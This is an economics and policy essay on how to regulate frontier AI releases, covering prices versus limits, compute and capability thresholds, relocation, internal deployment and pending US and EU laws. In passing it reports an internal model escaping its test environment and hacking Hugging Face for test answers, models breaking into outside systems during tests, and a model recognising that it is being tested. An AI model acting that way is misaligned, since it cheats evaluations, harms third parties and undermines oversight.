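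### Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities

A yes-or-no threshold is crude when a developer can choose how widely to deploy. The regulator can instead limit the scale of deployment or charge for each unit of it. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman (1974) showed that these two approaches are equivalent when the regulator knows everything, so any advantage of one over the other must come from uncertainty.

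Weitzman's regulator has to announce a single price or a single quantity before it knows the firm's costs. His own example is clean air, but the argument carries over to AI deployment. Let c be the rate at which a developer's gain from one more unit of deployment falls as the scale grows, and b the rate at which the harm from one more unit rises. The regulator doesn't know how high the developer's gains are, and σ² measures the variance of that unknown part. In these terms, the expected advantage of the charge over the limit is

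σ²(c − b)/(2c²).

The charge is better than the limit if c is larger than b, and worse if c is smaller. Under a charge, the developer adjusts its scale to its actual gains, which is useful if harm rises slowly with scale. If harm rises steeply, the same adjustment will sometimes lead the developer to choose a very dangerous scale.

Suppose a developer at scale q gains 20 − q from one more unit, plus or minus 2 with equal probability. One more unit causes harm of 15 at every scale in one case and 3q in the other. In both cases, the best limit is 5 units and the best charge is 15 per unit. Under that charge, the developer chooses 7 units if its gains are high and 3 if they are low.

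| Harm from one more unit | Average welfare with the charge | Average welfare with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Always 15 | 14.5 | 12.5 |
| Three times the current scale | 46 | 50 |

Fraud through a chatbot probably fits the first row, since each new group of users adds about as much harm as the last. The second row better fits a risk that stays small until a model is used widely enough to disrupt a power grid or a banking system. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price might attract too few planes, so ordering the flights directly is safer.

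Uncertainty about harm doesn't appear in the formula because misjudging the harm per unit lowers welfare equally under the charge and the limit, provided that the error is unrelated to the developer's gains. Weitzman assumed that the two were independent, but this is doubtful for AI because capability affects both. Suppose that in the first row of the table, the harm per unit is 17 when the developer's gains are high and 13 when they are low. Average welfare with the charge falls to 10.5, while the limit still gives 12.5. The limit does better, even though harm per unit doesn't rise with scale, because a developer facing the charge expands when expansion is most harmful.

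Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that when pollution crosses borders, each jurisdiction can use the same comparison of slopes to choose between a price and a quantity limit, if the uncertainties in different places are independent. For AI they often would not be, because companies in many countries deploy the same few models.

Weitzman acknowledged that there was no good theoretical reason to consider only a single price and a single quantity. He chose them because they are simple and common. A regulator that knows how harm varies with scale can do at least as well as either by using the kind of schedule that Kaplow and Shavell recommend.

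### Pricing harm or requiring the right conduct

Weitzman's formula depends on the shapes of the curves. In *Prices and Sanctions*, the legal scholar Robert Cooter (1984) considered what officials can find out. He argued that they should put a price on the harm if they can measure it better than they can identify the right conduct. Otherwise, they should require the right conduct and punish anyone who falls short.

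Exclusion and charges are sensitive to different errors. A summary by Living Economics explains that a person's costs jump when they violate a standard, so most people obey a reasonable one and the exact penalty matters less than the choice of standard. A price creates no such jump, and people respond to every change in it.

Suppose each unit of monitoring prevents expected harm of 3, and a developer's cost of adding another unit equals the number of units it already has. The ideal amount is then three units. If the regulator requires three units, the developer will provide them whether the fine is 20 or 2,000. If the regulator charges for harm at half the true rate, the developer will provide only 1.5 units. A requirement works less well when developers' costs differ. A second developer whose costs are three times as high should provide one unit, but the requirement makes it spend 13.5 to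 prevent harm of 9. An accurate charge would lead both developers to provide the ideal amount.

Officials may be in a weak position on both counts for frontier AI. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that regulators have limited expertise and that developers are best placed to devise new safety practices. They also think regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. They therefore recommend starting with broad principles and close supervision and moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves.

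An official can be confident that a developer should protect dangerous model weights from theft without knowing how many dollars of harm a theft would cause. Cooter's test therefore favours a security requirement over a charge. The official would find it much harder to know how much harm a particular model will do after release, or exactly how much testing it needs.

### Training compute

The regulator also needs something to measure. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues proposed using training compute only to select models for closer scrutiny. Evidence from 2026 suggests that compute is a weak indicator even for that purpose.

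Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, some by a wide margin. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold could miss capable models and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. In that incident, an internal OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to get the test answers, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #179 Part 1* (2026).

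An outside review supports the claim that compute no longer explains recent progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause.

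Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25, although it expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors'. A lower threshold helps only temporarily. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a tenfold reduction in the threshold makes up for about two years of progress. A lower threshold also covers more weak models from less efficient developers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend letting policymakers replace the measure itself as well as update the number.

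Outsiders can't easily check compute either. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found no reliable compute estimates for recent models. It quotes a guess of about 10^27 operations for Anthropic's Mythos, based on the company's overall supply of computing power. A regulator would need to get the figures from the developers.

### Capability tests and risk estimates

Capability tests measure something closer to what a regulator cares about. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a test in which novices attempt a simulated series of steps towards a biological weapon. Only some of them have access to the model, and the difference in success rates between the two groups shows how much the model helps.

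General measures of capability are cheaper but have substantial errors. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154 on an index that combines many tests, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. If those scores are about as uncertain as Epoch's, a threshold of 178 would permit Opus 5.5 and stop Fable 5.2 because of a two-point difference, which is smaller than the likely error.

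Tests also become less informative as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, but it is hard to score much above 93% because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releases partly by showing that a model's risk is below some upper bound. A model that fails an easy test of a dangerous skill is probably below that bound, but a model that passes every available test could be just above it or far above it.

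Estimating risk directly would avoid having to guess how capability turns into harm. US aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to one per billion flight-hours, and regulators can check such figures against decades of data on aircraft parts. No similar record exists for AI catastrophes. Koessler and colleagues instead suggest choosing an acceptable level of risk, tracing the ways a model could cause harm, and working out the capability at which the risk would exceed that level. Developers then test whether a model has that capability. Any error in tracing the harm carries over into the capability threshold.

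Estimation has improved in some respects since 2024. METR, for example, has had access to Anthropic's data. But Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that even with that access, METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times. The speed of improvement is much easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe. For now, capability tests with a margin for error still seem the best basis for a deployment threshold.

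### A weak threshold on the wrong company

A threshold can reduce safety even when the measurement is perfect. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a generalist that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Each can invest in making the final product safer, which raises the revenue they share. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both.

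In a simple case, the product earns 2 per unit of safety, the two companies split the revenue equally, and each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds.

| Minimum safety | Added by generalist | Added by specialist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 for the specialist's product | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
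| 0.6 for the generalist's model and 1.2 for the specialist's product | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

When only the specialist faces a minimum of 0.8, the generalist can stop investing in safety because the specialist has to make up the difference. The generalist loses 0.2 in revenue but saves 0.25 in costs. Final safety is lower than it would have been without regulation. The last row shows that minimums on both companies can raise both safety and profits, because each company can count on the other to meet its minimum.

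Laufer and colleagues find that regulation can backfire in a wide range of settings, as long as the generalist would have invested something in safety without regulation and the specialist would have made a profit. In one example with three specialists, a minimum safety requirement for the specialists lowered safety in two of their three markets, and total safety fell.

Under a charge, by contrast, the generalist in the simple case would keep investing in safety because its own contribution would still raise the final level. If the specialist's charge fell by 0.4 for each unit of safety, the specialist would add 0.7 and the generalist would still add 0.5, so final safety would rise to 1.2. This assumes that the specialist can afford the charge and that the revenue split doesn't change.

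The result may matter less for catastrophic risk, because customers who will pay for a chatbot that gives safe medical advice may not pay more for one that is less useful to terrorists. If the generalist wouldn't have invested in preventing that kind of harm anyway, a weak rule for specialists would displace little investment.

### Crowding just below the line

A threshold gives developers that would score slightly above it a reason not to exceed it. Suppose a model that scores above 100 needs safeguards costing 2, and each extra point of capability is worth 0.1 to its developer. A developer that would have scored 110 loses 1 by stopping at 100 but saves 2. Every developer that would have scored between 100 and 120 therefore stops at 100. The threshold has probably reduced risk if these developers build weaker models, but it hasn't if they only find ways to lower the score.

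Pretraining loss, which OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed as the basis for shared limits, would be easy to manipulate in this way. Pachocki favours it because it sums up broad ability in one number and is available before later training begins. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that it is an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks to using it as a limit. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model, by changing how training ends or adding a second training objective. They would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss. A developer could lower a general capability score only by selling a worse product or cheating on the test.

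A limit on loss could also push developers towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their capability scores were about 130, 133 and 140.5. Kaplan argues that this route may be less safe, because heavy training on flawed tasks can teach bad behaviour. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models that went through later training together, the smallest had the worst misalignment score, 3.19, and the largest had the best, 2.67. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan cautions that this evidence is preliminary, since the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

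The number of Claude models below the threshold of 10^26 operations probably does not reflect an effort to avoid it. Developers avoiding a threshold would tend to stop just short of it, but many of these models used far less compute. Anthropic has also asked for a lower threshold.

If a regulator expects every developer to understate its score by 10 points, it can move the line from 100 to 90, but that would bar an honest developer with a score of 95. A smoothly rising charge removes the jump that causes crowding, but it gives every developer a reason to lower its score, including those far from any line. If the charge is 0.05 per point, a developer that spends 0.2 to hide 10 points saves 0.5 in charges, whatever its starting score. Kaplan proposes combining several measures and giving independent evaluators access inside the companies, which would make either policy harder to cheat.

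### Whether a charge needs better estimates

A charge can sort developers into those that deploy and those that don't with a test no more precise than the one used for a pass mark. In the earlier test with a pass mark of 1.2, about 2.6% of the models that pass are dangerous, as are about 43% of those that fail, so the expected harm is 1.5 for a model that passes and 9.6 for one that fails. The regulator could charge developers those amounts. A developer whose release is worth 4 would then deploy only if its model passed. One whose release is worth 11 would deploy either way, and society would gain about 1.4 on average from its failing models, which a strict pass mark would have barred.

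The charge requires a better estimate of the size of the harm than the pass mark does. Suppose the regulator assumes that a dangerous model does harm of 21, but the true figure is 101. The expected harm from a failing model is then about 44, so a charge of 9.6 lets the more valuable developer deploy one at an average loss to society of 33. The pass mark still bars that model, and it admits passing models, whose expected harm of about 3.6 is slightly less than the 4 that the less valuable release is worth. A regulator that can rank models by danger but can't put a money value on catastrophe is therefore safer with the pass mark.

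A charge also needs finer measurement to reward safety improvements. A developer that cuts its model's chance of being dangerous from 2% to 1% reduces expected harm by 0.2, but a pass-fail test would hardly register the change. Weitzman gives the example of an open-pit mine, where nobody can measure how much pollution seeps into the ground but an inspector can easily check whether the mine has installed the right equipment. An AI regulator could similarly charge less to developers with safeguards it can inspect, if it has evidence of how much those safeguards reduce the risk.

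## What exclusion does to competition, relocation and internal use

A developer that can't release its model still has the model. It can move to another country, use the model only inside the company, publish the weights, sell the model to a licensed rival, or make it safer and apply again. A developer that stays out because a charge is too high has the same options, but a charge can change which one it prefers.

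### What a refused developer does next

Developer C gains 12 from releasing its model and causes expected harm of 20. Suppose it could cut that harm to 8 by spending 3 on safeguards. The table adds invented figures for its other options.

| What C does | C's profit before any charge | Expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Releases at home without safeguards | 12 | 20 |
| Releases at home with safeguards | 9 | 8 |
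| Releases from abroad without safeguards | 7 | 20 |
| Sells the model to a licensed rival, which adds the safeguards | 5 | 8 |
| Uses the model only internally | 4 | 6 |
| Publishes the weights | 1 | 30 |

If the regulator refuses C, C moves abroad. C's profit falls, but the expected harm is still 20 and the regulator can no longer inspect the model. If C can't move, it sells the model. If the regulator also blocks the sale, C uses the model internally.

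If the regulator instead charges for the expected harm of any release at home, C would keep only 1 with safeguards, so it moves abroad, as it would after a refusal. But if C can't move, the two policies have different results. A licensed rival would have to pay 8 to release the model and could offer C at most 1, so C keeps the model for internal use.

The charge works as intended only if it covers everything C could do with the model. C would then release at home with safeguards, pay 8 and keep 1, and no other option would do more for society.

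If a minimum-asset rule excluded C, selling to a richer company can help, because the buyer can pay for more of the harm. But if the regulator refused C's model because it was too dangerous, a buyer with a company-wide licence could still release it. Approval should therefore apply to a particular model.

Publishing the weights is C's worst option here, but a company that makes its money from chips or cloud computing might be more willing to do it. A ban that used SB 53's definition of deployment would cover publication, while a charge based on revenue would be close to zero for a developer that gave its weights away. Neither policy does much about weights published abroad, since people in the country can still download them.

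C might also reapply. Suppose the regulator permits expected harm of up to 5, and C could reach that level by spending 9. If it had no better alternative, C would spend the 9 and keep 3, even though the release would leave society 2 worse off. A charge would lead C to choose the cheaper safeguards. If C couldn't reduce expected harm below 8 at any price, the limit would give it no reason to spend anything on safety, but a charge still would.

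### When the riskiest developers have the best alternatives

Suppose A and B could earn only 3 and 1 abroad. After paying for their full expected harm, they keep 8 and 3 at home, so they stay. C keeps 1 at home and can earn 7 abroad, so only C leaves. To keep C, the regulator could require the safeguards and charge at most 2. The public would bear expected harm of 8 and receive 2, which is still better than harm of 20 from a developer beyond the regulator's reach.

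The Baron–Myerson analysis avoids this problem by assuming that a firm earns nothing if it refuses the regulator's terms. Martimort and Stole (2022), in *Participation constraints in discontinuous adverse selection models*, note that textbook models usually include a similar assumption, which fails when firms can deal with someone else. Jullien (2000), in *Participation constraints in adverse selection models*, worked out the best contract when what a firm would earn by refusing depends on its type. That contract may exclude firms in the middle of the range of types.

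Suppose a release is worth 10, the regulator puts no weight on profit, and three developers have costs of 4, 6 and 8. They could earn 4, 3 and 0 elsewhere. A payment of 8 to each gives them profits of 4, 2 and 0, so the second developer leaves and the other two are just willing to stay. The regulator gains 2 from each of those two, or 4 in total. A payment of 9 would keep all three, but the regulator would gain only 1 from each, or 3 in total.

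Good alternatives for efficient developers also weaken the case for excluding inefficient ones. In the earlier two-type example, let O be what the efficient developer can earn elsewhere. If O is less than the cost difference θH − θL, the shutdown condition becomes

(1 − ν)(S − θH) < ν(1 − α)(θH − θL − O).

The regulator must leave the efficient developer a profit of O anyway, so excluding the inefficient one saves less rent. With S = 10, costs of 4 and 8, α = 0 and half of the developers efficient, exclusion is worthwhile only if O is below 2.

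If O rises to 5, a fee of 8 attracts only the inefficient developer. No fee could do that when both developers' alternatives were worth nothing. Attracting only the inefficient developer would be useful if the efficient one were dangerous and its harm didn't cross the border after it left.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the most dangerous AI developers have the best alternatives. A large company may have offices and data centres in several countries, but it may also depend heavily on customers at home.

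### Countries that compete for developers

A country can make leaving less attractive by applying its rule to sales instead of to the developer's location. If 5 of the 7 that C would earn after moving abroad came from customers in its home country, the rule would block those sales. Moving would then be worth only 2, and C would rather sell the model to a rival. But home users might lose access to a good product. Papyshev and Chan, in *AI regulatory strategies for digital sovereignty*, model a similar choice for European Union regulators, who have to balance local companies' market share against access to leading AI.

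A rule about sales also can't stop harm that crosses borders, such as a cyberattack by someone using a model abroad. Suppose a release is worth 5 to its developer and does expected harm of 4 in each of two countries. The two countries should together charge 8, which would stop the release. A country that counts only its own harm charges 4, so the developer goes ahead and the world loses 3. If each country expects the other to host the developer anyway, it expects to suffer the harm whatever it does, so even a charge of 1 is better than no revenue. The two may then undercut each other until the charge is close to zero. Refusing to host the developer also fails, because the country that refuses still suffers the harm.

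Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Lian and Schaab on how such strategic interaction between countries affects their incentives to regulate AI. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) describes a trade-off between arbitrage, where companies exploit differences between countries' rules, and fragmentation, where those rules are incompatible. Countries with similar interests may form clubs with common rules. In the example, a club of both countries could charge the full 8. But Lancieri expects conflicting interests to make such agreements difficult.

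Companies may overstate the risk that they will leave. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a 2023 report that OpenAI might leave the EU if the EU's rules were too strict. A company has a reason to say this even if it would not leave. The paper also cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. That is only indirect evidence for AI, since a company can serve a model from another country more easily than it can move a steelworks.

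Abiri argues that loosening safety rules wouldn't give a country a lasting lead, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The same figures are a problem for supporters of exclusion, because if foreign developers catch up that quickly, excluding a domestic developer may delay a dangerous capability by only a few months.

### Harm before release

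A deployment threshold applies when a model leaves the company, but a model can do harm before then. The OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face, for example, was internal. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during tests. Refusing a release doesn't prevent this kind of harm if a developer can run tests without permission. A regulator that demands more tests of hacking ability may even create more chances for such harm, unless the regulator also sets rules for how developers run the tests.

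A charge imposed at release has the same weakness. Liability for damages avoids it, because the victim of a break-in can sue even if the developer hasn't released the model. But the victim has to notice the break-in and trace it to the developer.

Developers use their own models for much more than testing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that companies often use versions of their models that comply with any request. They may also let internal models change code or start training runs, which no outside customer could do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. The more useful a model is for this work, the more its developer can gain without releasing it, so a refusal may have the least effect on the developers with the most capable models.

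Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026 and found gaps in all of them. The EU's AI Act exempts research on a model before it enters service but counts a company's own use as entering service, so it is unclear when research on an internal model stops being exempt. A bill before the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would prohibit deployment by developers that don't comply. But it defines deployment as giving someone access outside the developer's custody, so the prohibition wouldn't cover a purely internal model.

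SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to send regulators quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Developers must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, though neither law defines that term.

An internal model may also have no release date at which to apply a threshold. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day and gives it new tools. By March the model may be much more capable, but as Kwon and Casper point out, the company largely decides whether the changes are big enough to report.

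Outsiders also have difficulty knowing that an internal model exists. Users, researchers and journalists notice problems with a released model, but they don't see internal models. Under the federal bill, officials could demand a model's code and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. New York requires large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not their internal models. A regulator couldn't charge for internal use of a model it didn't know about.

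Nuclear regulators deal with this by placing inspectors at power plants. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that AI companies have trade secrets to protect, but argue that other industries have given regulators access while keeping them confidential.

### Prices and racing

Excluding a developer also affects the ones that remain. Suppose users buy 10 − p units at a price of p, as in the earlier demand curve, and each licensed firm has a cost of 4 per unit and chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given.

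| Licensed firms | Price | Units sold | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 9 |

Fewer firms mean higher prices and less use, which isn't always bad if use harms other people. For example, if each unit does expected harm of 2, the ideal amount is four units. The regulator could reach that amount by excluding two of the four firms, or by keeping all four and charging them 1 per unit. A charge of 2 would be too high, because four firms already sell less than a fully competitive market would. Users pay 6 per unit under either policy, but the two remaining firms earn 4 each under exclusion, while under the charge four firms earn 1 each and the government collects 4.

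This comparison applies only to harms that grow with use.

Fewer firms might also mean less racing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts resources towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect to lose from achieving AGI. Consolidation improves welfare in some circumstances.

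A company that isn't allowed to release its model can stay in the race by building more capable models for internal use, as long as it can raise money without selling them. A deployment threshold may therefore do more to raise prices than to slow the race.

### What the regulator learns from more firms

Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, find that a regulator learns less about a technology's dangers when more companies can tell it about them. In their model, a regulator decides whether to approve a new technology. The companies know how good their products would be but can only make recommendations, and the company with the best product takes the whole market.

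A new company has no profitable product to lose, so it recommends approval whenever it would win the market, even if its product would do harm. The regulator therefore learns nothing about quality from the recommendation. The incumbent already has a profitable product, so it recommends approval only if the new technology would be better and the incumbent itself would win the new market. More rivals make winning less likely.

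Suppose each company's new product has a 50% chance of being better than the incumbent's existing one, and the regulator fears harm so much that it approves only on the incumbent's advice. With n companies, the chance of approval is (1 − 0.5ⁿ)/n.

| Companies, including the incumbent | Chance that the best new product is an improvement | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 38% |
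| 4 | 94% | 23% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

As more companies compete, the technology becomes more promising and the regulator becomes less likely to approve it. Callander and Li show that the regulator would do best with a single company, unless there are enough competitors for it to approve the technology by default. Beyond that number, more competition can help, because the best of many products is probably good. But the regulator is then less likely to hear about a technology that would do harm.

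In the 1930s, for example, RCA, the incumbent in radio, told the US regulator that FM would interfere with existing AM stations and with television. The regulator restricted FM, which delayed its spread by more than a decade.

The result depends on the regulator having only companies' recommendations to rely on. Callander and Li say their model doesn't cover cases where companies can provide hard evidence, so better safety tests would weaken their argument against competition. They also assume a company with nothing to gain stays silent. If rivals had to help pay for a catastrophe, as Friedman proposes, they would have a reason to warn the regulator, and having more rivals might then be useful.

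Callander and Li suggest ways to keep some of the benefits of competition, such as delaying rivals' entry or allowing takeovers. Delayed entry makes the incumbent more willing to recommend a new technology, because it can profit before rivals arrive.

### Whether licensing protects incumbents

In the pricing example, excluding two of the four firms raises each remaining firm's profit from 1.4 to 4, while the charge cuts every firm's profit to 1. Firms that expect to keep their licences therefore have a reason to lobby for exclusion and against a charge, even though both policies lead to the same price and amount of use.

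Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that the first companies in a new industry also gain political power first, and can use it to promote standards that suit their technology. Later entrants may then copy the incumbents' approach to avoid trouble, so other approaches, some perhaps safer, go untried. Callander recommends giving authority to an independent agency before the industry becomes too powerful, although the industry might capture the agency too.

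So far, many technology companies have used their influence to oppose regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how they have promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen promoted the same idea in an essay against AI safety regulation. This opposition doesn't settle whether licensing would protect incumbents, because a company may oppose regulation in general and still try to shape any rules that pass.

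Supporters of licensing reply that a high size threshold would spare small firms. SB 53 already limits some of its duties to developers with revenue above $500 million. If a licence used the same threshold and cost $50 million a year to comply with, start-ups below the threshold would pay nothing, a company just above it would spend about 10% of its revenue, and a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1%.

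This is a good answer for start-ups that build on other companies' models or train small ones. It is less convincing for the companies most likely to challenge the leaders, because they would have to cross the threshold to do so. The cost would fall on them just as they began to compete, and would deter them as a large test fee deters small entrants. The regulator could reduce this problem by phasing in the cost as revenue grows.

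A revenue threshold also exempts small developers with dangerous models. A capability threshold would cover them, but it would no longer exempt firms just for being small. If the aim is to prevent catastrophe, the regulator should probably accept this and subsidise the tests for small developers, so that whether they can deploy depends on how dangerous their models are rather than on whether they can afford testing.

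## Existing rules and current proposals

As of December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union requires developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose AI model, or charges them according to how dangerous their models are. California's law mostly requires reports, and New York's soon will. The EU can also take a model off the market. Several proposals in the US Congress would let the government block models, while the main ideas for charging developers come from nonprofits and researchers.

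### Laws that require reports

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Illinois will add yearly independent compliance audits from 2028. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets the state block a model's release.

SB 53 gives some legal force to companies' own deployment thresholds. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't. A developer whose framework forbids releasing a model above some level of capability therefore breaks the law if it releases one anyway. But the developer can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

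Under both laws, the state has to prove that a developer broke a rule, for example by hiding an incident, but doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous. A developer can report a large risk and still release the model if its own framework allows that.

Lawmakers in both states tried to go further. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), California's SB 1047 would have prohibited releasing or using models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in its first version of the RAISE Act, but the final version does not include it.

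In November 2026, Governor Newsom proposed giving California a power to exclude. The state could order an emergency shutdown when an AI system poses an imminent danger and its developer can't or won't contain it, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. The plan would also let the state cap the computing power a company uses to have AI do AI research, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Both measures are recommendations to the legislature, which returns on December 7.

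### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act sets a lower compute threshold than California's law, at 10^25 operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses a systemic risk, roughly a risk of serious harm on a large scale. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. The developer of any model classified this way must test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents, but doesn't need permission to release it.

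The Commission can evaluate such a model itself. Under Article 93, it can then ask the developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had this power since August 2026. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion.

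The burden of proof shifts from the developer to the Commission. A developer above the threshold has to show why the extra duties shouldn't apply to it. The Commission can demand more safeguards only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, and it can restrict a model only where that is "necessary and appropriate". Meeting these conditions is easier than showing that a catastrophe is imminent, but a model stays on the market if nobody has good evidence about its risk.

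The Act also provides for the regulatory sandboxes mentioned earlier, in which a company tests an AI system under official supervision for a limited time. The company must pay for any harm it does to others, but regulators can't fine it under the Act if it follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith. Regulators can stop the test if they find a serious risk that can't be adequately reduced. A sandbox therefore combines limits on testing with an ex post charge for harm.

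### Stopping a model under American export law

The US government's official policy relies on voluntary cooperation from developers. An executive order of June 2, 2026, asks agencies to set up a framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

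Ten days later, the government forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. To do this, the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law", according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The government lifted the order only after Anthropic added safeguards, so in practice Anthropic had to satisfy the government even though no licensing law existed.

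### Bills that would let the government refuse a release

Three federal proposals would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and notes that none would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Its July 2026 version covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and puts those that spend more on AI development in higher tiers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Federally licensed independent organizations would check the developers' work. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, including one used only inside the company, as *The FRONTIER Act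 barely creates its implementing office* points out. Trahan has since revised the bill so that stronger state laws survive, but it still sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would create a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act.

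The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them internally or publicly. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Most of this would take 18 months to start, but emergency powers would begin almost at once. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), says those powers are for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

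The SAFE draft is unusual because it would also charge developers, by making them liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This rule would seem to cover an agent that hacked a company without being told to. It might not cover a model that helped a terrorist at the terrorist's request, so the standards and the power to block would have to deal with deliberate misuse.

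Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would make exclusion much harder. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports an objection from the advocate Nathan Calvin that the court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but wouldn't have to consider the harm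 from leaving the model available.

Anthropic promised changes after the criticism and has since changed its position. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that, under his proposal, the government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. The government would have to show only that safeguards hadn't kept up, which is far easier than proving that a catastrophe is imminent.

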